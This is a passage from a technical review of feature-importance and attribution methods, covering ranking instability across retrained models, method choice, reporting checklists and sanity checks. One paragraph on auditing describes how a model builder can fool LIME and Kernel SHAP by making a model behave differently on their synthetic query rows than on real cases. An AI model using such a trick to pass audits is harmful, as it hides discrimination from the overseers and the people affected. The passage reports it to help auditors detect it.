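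The study proposes using disagreement between the rankings as a warning. For each case, an analyst averages the rank correlations between all pairs of models that predict the same class. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time. When it was below 0.5, the fifth agreed 34% of the time. Thackshanaramana chose these cutoffs using the same datasets, so they may work less well elsewhere.

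### Retraining and rerunning

The same study reports that pairs of XGBoost models agreed perfectly when retrained with only the random seed changed. XGBoost is a popular kind of boosted tree, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) points out that XGBoost gives identical results for every seed unless it trains on random subsets of the rows or columns. Thackshanaramana used the default settings, which include no such subsets, so the models in each pair were probably identical.

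The rankings change when training uses random subsets. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on measurements of breast tumors with 30 features, which form 435 pairs, and recorded how often retraining reversed the order of each pair. For the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, the flip rate was 48%, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

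The order of two features becomes unreliable when they carry similar information and matter about equally. High correlation alone was not enough. Another pair of tumor features had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important than the other. In loan data from LendingClub, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

Stability also depended on the importance measure. In one comparison on the tumor data, 41% of pairs had flip rates above 10% under SHAP, compared with 91% under permutation importance. Many of the permutation flips probably involve features with scores close to zero, whose order is mostly noise.

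Some methods also vary from run to run on a fixed model because they rely on random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this variation. Caraker and colleagues measured it by running Kernel SHAP 20 times on one neural network trained on the tumor data, each time with a different sample of 50 background cases. About 11% of feature pairs had flip rates above 10%. Raising the sample to 200 cases cut this to 4%. When they trained 20 networks instead, 87% of pairs had flip rates above 10%. An analyst can reduce the sampling noise with more computation, but this doesn't remove the variation between trained models.

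A simulation of 10,000 loan applications, with five correlated features describing income, illustrates how such disagreement could affect individuals. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and identified the top reason for each refusal. For 43% of the refused applicants, the top reason depended on the model. The features were designed to have a correlation of 0.7, so the figure does not estimate how many real applicants are affected.

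### Can one ranking suit every retrained model?

Caraker and colleagues argue that no ranking can avoid this problem. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

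Suppose retraining can produce one model in which perimeter matters more than area and another in which area matters more. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say perimeter. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is not faithful to the second. If it put area first instead, it would not be faithful to the first. The argument works for any importance measure, because it relies only on the fact that the order can reverse.

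The proof is correct and, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, simple. It follows almost directly from the definitions. Faithfulness requires the ranking to change with the model, while stability requires it to stay the same, so a ranking can't have both properties when the models differ. The proof's practical importance depends on how often reversals occur and whether anyone needs all three properties.

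A bank that uses one fixed model doesn't need stability and can publish that model's ranking, which is faithful and complete. But if the bank retrains the model every month, two identical applicants may receive different reasons for the same refusal. A scientist who wants to learn about tumors has an even bigger problem, because the order of perimeter and area in one model depends largely on chance during training.

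Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and looked at feature pairs with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models reversed the usual order of importance. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

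The survey counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features reversed in three or more of 20 models, so a reversal between the 40th and 41st features counted as much as one at the top. The 68% figure is therefore not the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, although the paper's introduction describes it that way. Datasets with more features also have more pairs, and so more chances to cross the threshold. Caraker and colleagues call 68% conservative because 20 models can miss some unstable pairs, but a sample that small can also count pairs that rarely reverse. A pair that reverses in only 5% of models in the long run has about a 7.5% chance of reversing in three or more out of 20.

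Some reversals also matter less than others. In the tumor data, perimeter and area had average importances of 0.940 and 0.901 over all 50 models. Thackshanaramana argues that, with enough data, tree models that make the same predictions converge to the same Shapley values. Caraker and colleagues maintain that the order of two interchangeable features remains equally likely to go either way even with unlimited data. Both can be right, because if the two importances approach the same value, their order can keep changing while the difference between them becomes too small to matter.

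### Bounds that depend on extra assumptions

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint by three independent researchers. They checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This makes an error in the logic unlikely, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions describe real models. The basic argument assumes only that a reversal is possible, while the paper's formulas for the size of the distortion depend on several added axioms.

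Suppose two features in a boosted-tree model carry similar information and have a correlation of ρ. The first tree uses one of them, and later trees work on the errors that remain, so the second feature can contribute only the part of its variance that the first doesn't share, which is 1 − ρ². If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the first feature has 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the second. Caraker and colleagues compared this predicted ratio with the actual ratio of splits in trees of different depths.

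| Correlation | Predicted ratio | One question deep | Three deep | Six deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The formula fits well at a correlation of 0.5 for the shallowest trees, but at high correlations it predicts a ratio about five times too large. Correcting for the information lost in each yes-or-no question improves the fit for the shallowest trees. Caraker and colleagues advise treating their quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude estimates. Even that overstates the accuracy for trees three questions deep, where the ratio hardly depends on the correlation.

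### Averaging models and reporting ties

Since the three properties conflict, Caraker and colleagues suggest giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie when the difference between two features is too small to distinguish from noise. The original model still makes the predictions.

Averaging helps if one feature really is more important. Let Δ be the true gap between two features and σ the standard deviation of the gap from one model to the next. The paper's formula for the number of models is

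M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

The average over 11 models has roughly a 95% chance of giving the right order when the gap is half of σ. When the gap is a tenth of σ, the same chance requires 271 models.

If the two features are interchangeable, averaging can't put them in a stable order, because the average difference is equally likely to be slightly positive or slightly negative however many models are averaged. Reporting them as tied makes the ranking stable.

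In artificial data, averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1%. For perimeter and area in the tumor data, it was still 30%. The paper reports a rate of zero for 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so there was presumably only one average and nothing to compare it with. On Taiwanese credit card data, one pair of monthly bills still had a flip rate of 16% with 25 models.

An averaged ranking describes what models of this kind tend to learn from the data. That suits the tumor scientist but not someone who was refused a loan, because the averaged ranking may list a feature that the bank's own model barely used.

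### Where the evidence is thin

None of these studies shows how much a causal ranking typically differs from the others on real data. Krishna and colleagues compared Shapley values, LIME and gradients, and the studies of retraining relied mostly on SHAP. A trustworthy causal ranking requires a known causal graph or an experiment on every feature, and few datasets have either. A randomized trial usually establishes the effect of one treatment, which is not enough to rank twenty features. The bike rental and medical comparisons of causal Shapley values used causal graphs that the researchers had assumed or inferred, so any error in a graph would show up as disagreement between methods.

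Principal components are even rarer in these comparisons. The diabetes study included them, but it covered only one dataset with eight features. Most of what we know about the size of both gaps therefore comes from simulations, in which the designer chooses the features' correlations and weights. The designer can widen the gap between variance and permutation, for example, by shrinking column D and raising its weight.

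## Which method should a practitioner choose?

The right method depends mostly on the decision the ranking is for. A bank deciding which credit check to stop buying and an applicant deciding how to get a loan need different rankings of the same features. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) recommends choosing by properties of the dataset, such as noise, correlation and class balance. These affect how well a method works, but they are useful only after the analyst knows what decision the ranking is for.

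### A procedure in seven steps

1. Write down the decision, such as "which blood test can the clinic stop buying?" "Find the important features" is too vague to point to a method.
2. Name the object of the question: the data, one fitted model, or the world. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* uses separate words for the last two, "importance" for a feature's usefulness in prediction and "impact" for its effect on a business or medical outcome.
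3. Name the change you have in mind: shuffling a column, removing it and retraining, or setting it to a value. If you set a value, say whether the other columns stay fixed or respond.
4. Check how well the other features predict each one, and group near-duplicates.
5. If the question is about the world, ask whether you could defend a causal graph to someone who knows the subject. If not, run an experiment or make claims only about prediction.
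6. Repeat the calculation with new random seeds. If the conclusion concerns more than one fitted model, retrain the model as well.
7. Report a tie wherever the order changes between repetitions.

The first three steps usually leave only one or two suitable methods. Repetition can't correct a mistake in these steps because a result can be stable and still concern the wrong kind of relevance, as Raskutti and colleagues point out. In the six-column example, for instance, the variance ranking puts N first in practically every sample.

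Step 4 has no natural cutoff. An analyst who grouped only columns with correlations above 0.8 would keep B1, B2 and B3 apart, because their correlations are 0.5. This would change the ranking, since a plain shuffle places the three columns above D as a group but below it individually. Knowing that they share a source is a better reason to group them than any correlation threshold.

### Compressing the data

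Principal components suit an analyst who wants to store or plot a table using fewer numbers. In the six-column example, the first two components keep 97.9% of the variance. Permutation importance would be misleading here because it gives N a score of zero, even though dropping N would lose 93.4% of the variance.

If the compressed table will be the input to a classifier, however, the analyst needs a method that uses the classes or the classifier's outputs. The discarded components can contain a column that the classifier relies on, as they do with D.

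### Dropping a costly column

Retraining suits a practitioner who is deciding whether to drop a column, because it measures how well a model can do without it. Suppose B1 is an expensive test. A plain shuffle of B1 changes 15.5% of predictions, but the best new classifier without B1 would differ from the old one on only 7.5% of cases. The shuffle overstates the loss because the old classifier can't adjust its weights.

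The losses from removing several columns don't simply add up. Removing A alone causes no loss, but removing the B columns causes a much larger loss once A is gone. It is safer to remove one column at a time and recalculate the scores after each removal.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* separates three questions a doctor might have about a biomarker: whether it is associated with the disease, whether it adds anything to all the other biomarkers, and whether a particular set of others can replace it. Each question needs a different score. A clinic that will keep only two other tests should therefore compare a model using those two with a model that also uses the biomarker.

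### Finding a leaked or forbidden input

A leaked column contains information that won't be available when the model is in use, such as the hospital ward assigned after a diagnosis. A forbidden column is one that law or policy excludes. A plain shuffle is suitable for both, because the analyst wants to know whether the fitted model uses the column. The analyst should record changes in the score, since a small dependence may not move any case across the threshold.

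Conditional permutation and retraining can fail to detect a leaked column if the table also contains a duplicate of it, such as the ward's telephone number. Training a small model on each column alone is a quick additional check. If one column predicts the outcome almost perfectly, it may be a leak.

An auditor also has to consider whether the model's builder is cooperating. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack on LIME and Kernel SHAP, both of which query the model with unrealistic rows of data. A builder can train a model that discriminates on real cases but not on these rows, so the explanations look harmless. Testing the model on realistic cases makes the discrimination harder to hide.

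### Telling an applicant what to change

Suppose the six-column classifier refuses an applicant whose score is −2. The applicant could reach the threshold by changing any one of these quantities:

| Quantity | Increase needed | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Measured in standard deviations, A needs the smallest change because all three B columns rise with it, even though the classifier doesn't use A itself. A practitioner would never identify A from a ranking by marginal Shapley values. The right method here is an intervention in the world, restricted to things the applicant can change. Standard deviations don't measure effort, so D may still be easier to change than A.

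Without a defensible causal graph, the bank can still say which entries counted against the applicant and which different entries would have led to approval. It can't promise that changing one thing in real life would leave the others unchanged. Conditional Shapley values are a poor guide to what the applicant should change because they can point to a proxy, and changing a proxy may affect neither the score nor the applicant's ability to repay.

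Another mistake is to read an attribution as the effect of a one-unit change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports this mistake in published applied papers. For a case with D = 0.01, the marginal Shapley value of D is 0.25, but raising D by one would raise the score by 25.

### Choosing a variable for a laboratory experiment

For a first shortlist, missing a real cause is often worse than testing a few extra candidates, so methods that spread credit over correlated features are useful, as in the leukemia simulation by Chen and colleagues. The marginal values of a sparse model can mislead because they give no credit to genes that the model left out.

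The choice of the first experiment also depends on what the researcher would learn from it. In the six-column example, four causal graphs fit the data equally well, with A, B1, B2 or B3 as the root. Raising A would show which graph is correct. If all three B columns rise, A is the root, and if one of them doesn't move, that column is the root. A is therefore a good choice for an experiment, even though its permutation importance is zero.

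Raskutti and colleagues discuss experiments that reduce one gene's activity and measure the response of all the others. Comparing treated with untreated cells gives the gene's total effect, through any route. They argue that drug developers should care more about the direct effect, which excludes routes through other genes. This is doubtful as a general rule, because column A has no direct effect on the score, yet raising it by one standard deviation moves the score more than raising any other column. The direct effect is more useful for working out how the genes are connected.

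The procedure itself can disturb a cell, whichever gene it targets. A model that predicts the same response to every treatment can therefore look accurate when treated cells are compared only with untreated ones, so researchers should also compare treatments with each other.

### Auditing for a protected trait

Suppose A is a protected trait. A plain shuffle correctly shows that the classifier doesn't use A, but the classifier still puts 74.8% of people with above-average A in class 1, compared with 25.2% of the others. An auditor can find this gap without an importance ranking by comparing the two groups' predictions, which requires data on the trait.

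Whether the gap is unfair depends on the standard. Demographic parity forbids any such gap, while judging counterfactual fairness requires a causal graph. Raskutti and colleagues also describe equalized odds, which compares only people with the same true outcome, and equality of opportunity, which compares only people with the favorable outcome, such as borrowers who repay.

To find the proxies, the auditor can try to predict the trait from the other columns. One B column explains 50% of the variance of A, two explain 67%, and all three explain 75%, so removing one B column would leave most of the information about A in the table. Raskutti and colleagues treat proxy detection as a test of whether a feature adds information about the trait once all the other features are known. This test would miss two identical zip code columns, because neither adds information once the other is known. It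 is safer to test possible proxies as a group.

Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional Shapley values to detect such bias, because these values can be nonzero for a trait that isn't an input to the model. They acknowledge that simpler approaches, such as looking at correlations, also work.

### What each method needs

In this table, p is the number of features and R is the number of times the analyst shuffles each one. One pass means running the model once on every test case.

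| Method | Needs labels | Needs the model | Needs a graph | Needs retraining | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | No | No | No | No | None |
| Plain permutation | Only to measure error | Yes | No | No | 1 + pR passes |
| Conditional permutation | Only to measure error | Yes | No | No, but p models of the features | 1 + pR passes |
| Leave-one-out retraining | Yes | Yes, for comparison | No | p times | 1 + p passes |
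| Impurity importance of a forest | Yes, for training | Yes | No | No | None |
| Impurity importance of a surrogate | No | Yes | No | One surrogate | 1 pass |
| Marginal Shapley values | No | Yes | No | No | Up to 2ᵖ feature sets per case |
| Conditional Shapley values | No | Yes | No | No, but a model of the features | Up to 2ᵖ feature sets per case |
| Causal Shapley values | No | Yes | Yes, at least a partial order | No, but a model of the features | Up to 2ᵖ feature sets per case |

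With 20 features and 10 shuffles each, permutation importance takes 201 passes over the data. An exact Shapley calculation uses 1,048,576 feature sets for every case, and each set requires many evaluations to average over the features outside it.

Some models allow faster calculations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree models, computes exact Shapley values without the running time doubling with each added feature. For linear models with Gaussian features, Chen and colleagues found a way to do the slow part of the conditional calculation once and reuse the result for every case. In their simulations, sampled estimates of conditional values converged more slowly when the features were more strongly correlated.

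### Diagnosing a conflict

Many data scientists settle conflicts between methods with personal rules of thumb. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) proposes a more systematic protocol, in which the practitioner checks for several harmless explanations before treating a difference as a real disagreement.

Analysts should first check that both methods explain the same output. If one explains the probability of default and the other the probability of repayment, every sign is reversed. The methods must also use the same feature grouping, because a ranking of individual columns can't be compared with a ranking of groups. Analysts should also confirm that both used the same cases and model version.

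The practitioner next chooses a value function and a baseline. In a case with B1 = 2, B2 = −1, B3 = 0.5 and D = 0.01, D contributes 0.25 to the score compared with a baseline of zero in every column, less than any B column. If the baseline is a refused case with D = −0.1 and zeros elsewhere, D contributes 2.75 and ranks first. Both results are correct. According to the survey, this kind of dependence is a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or claim that their result is the only valid one.

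The last check is for sampling error. Using four times as many samples roughly halves the random error, so a conflict that shrinks by about half is probably noise. If the conflict remains after all these checks, it comes from either a bug or a difference in how the methods combine the same information. For example, LIME fits a linear model, while Shapley values average over the orders in which features can be added.

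The protocol was designed for explanations of single predictions, but it also helps with feature rankings for a whole model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* describes a data scientist who trained a random forest on 731 days of bike rentals. The rankings from permutation and retraining shared four of their top six features but ordered them differently. Both methods used the same model, data and error measure, but one shuffled features and the other retrained the model, so she doesn't have to decide which ranking is right. The guide concludes from the retraining scores that several features, including season and wind speed, carry information that the others lack. This conclusion also requires the scores to be larger than chance would produce, which a ranking doesn't show.

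### Reporting the result

The same survey proposes that anyone who publishes an attribution should report ten items:

1. the model, how it was trained, and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling before display
3. the baseline or reference cases
4. the value function, or the way the method alters inputs
5. the path from the baseline, or the way the method samples feature sets
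6. the formal properties that the method does and doesn't satisfy
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty
8. whether the result changes when the model's parameters or the training labels are randomized
9. at least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability
10. the known problems that could affect this application

The survey's example of a credit-risk model with 14 features is only a paragraph long. It lists 1,000 reference cases and includes a warning that the correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio affects the marginal Shapley values.

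The checklist is a proposal. It has no item for the decision that the attribution will inform, or for how the result changes across retrained models. An analyst can easily add both, along with the causal graph if the result depends on one. For item 9, a single measure of faithfulness is weak evidence because these measures often disagree.

### Checks with a known answer

An analyst can test a method by planting a feature that the model must use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a version for text classifiers, in which researchers insert a shortcut word into the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. For a table, the analyst could add a column that matches the class in 90% of training cases. The analyst needs to confirm that the trained model uses this column, because a low rank would be correct if it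 didn't. Passing this test doesn't show that the method can find weaker effects or divide credit sensibly between correlated features.

The opposite test adds columns of noise and checks which features rank above them. Shuffled copies of real columns work well because they have the same number of distinct values as the originals, which matters for impurity importance. One noise column isn't enough, since a similar useless feature has an even chance of ranking above it. With 20, that feature would rank above all of them only about 5% of the time. This test can't expose a proxy, because a proxy carries information.

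A practitioner can test whether a feature ranking describes the model by randomizing the model's parameters and checking whether the ranking changes. A variance ranking stays the same, so it can't explain what the model learned. Passing this test is necessary but doesn't prove that a ranking is accurate.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* compares methods on 10,000 artificial cases with five features. The response depends on x₄, x₅ and their product. x₃ is close to x₄, while x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical and irrelevant to the response. A linear model with product terms learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which almost cancels in the original data. Plain permutation broke this cancellation and gave both features importance. Conditional permutation and retraining gave them none.

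Both x₄ and x₅ add information once the other features are known, although the guide says that only x₅ does. The feature x₄ differs slightly from x₃, and the response depends on that difference. Removing x₅ raises the lowest possible squared error from 0.01 to about 2, while removing x₄ raises it to 0.03, which is easy to miss on a chart scaled to x₅.

### Should analysts average several methods?

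Averaging repeated runs of one method reduces sampling noise, and averaging over retrained models helps with questions about models in general. Averaging different methods is harder to justify because they may measure different things.

When an analyst averages rankings from several methods, the column that comes first can depend on which methods are included. In the six-column example, suppose the analyst averages the columns' ranks by variance, by a plain shuffle and by the first tree split. The B columns come first with an average rank of 3, followed by A (3.8), D (4) and N (4.2), even though none of the three methods ranks a B column first. If the analyst adds the ranking by real interventions, A comes first.

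In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a group of cooperating language models would answer a question correctly. The classifiers used 245 features, most of which measured how uncertain the models were as they wrote. The researchers averaged feature importances over two kinds of boosted tree, which makes the result less dependent on one algorithm. To select features for a causal analysis, they combined rankings from tree models, logistic regression and several measures of association, and dropped one feature from each pair with a correlation above 0.85, which left 28 features.

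A combined ranking is reasonable for shortlisting features, where a high position in any one list may justify keeping a feature. But the shortlist can omit a confounder that predicts the outcome only weakly. The estimated effects passed three robustness tests, including one that replaced the supposed cause with random values, but these tests can't rule out a confounder missing from the data.

Zhao and colleagues also treat agreement between methods as evidence that their importance results are robust. One feature, whether a single model answered the question correctly, ranked first under four of five methods and third under the other. The methods agreed much less on lower-ranked features. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the tree and logistic regression ranks, the fourth-best feature had an average of 23, so at least one of the two methods ranked it 23rd or lower.

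Agreement is most informative when methods are used to answer the same question but are prone to different errors. Conditional permutation depends on how well the analyst models the features, while retraining depends on how well the new classifier learns. If both show that a column adds information, the result is less likely to come from an error in one of them. Agreement can also be useful when the methods answer different questions, because the decision may not depend on which question the analyst picks. For example, when the six columns are independent, every method except variance ranks D first.

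Agreement between methods is weak evidence when they share a flaw, as permutation importance and SHAP often do. Three of the five methods that Zhao and colleagues compared score each feature on its own, so all three would miss an exclusive-or between features.

Another option is to show the methods' results side by side instead of averaging them. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that displays a random forest's decision rules next to explanations from TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME. Users look for contradictions and compare them with what they know about the subject. Agreement between the two SHAP methods adds little evidence, since both estimate Shapley values, but a conflict between a rule and an attribution may be worth checking. Three specialists tried the interface and found it useful for identifying influential features, although the one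 without a background in explanation methods had trouble connecting the rules to the attributions. The study was too small to show whether such comparisons lead to better decisions.
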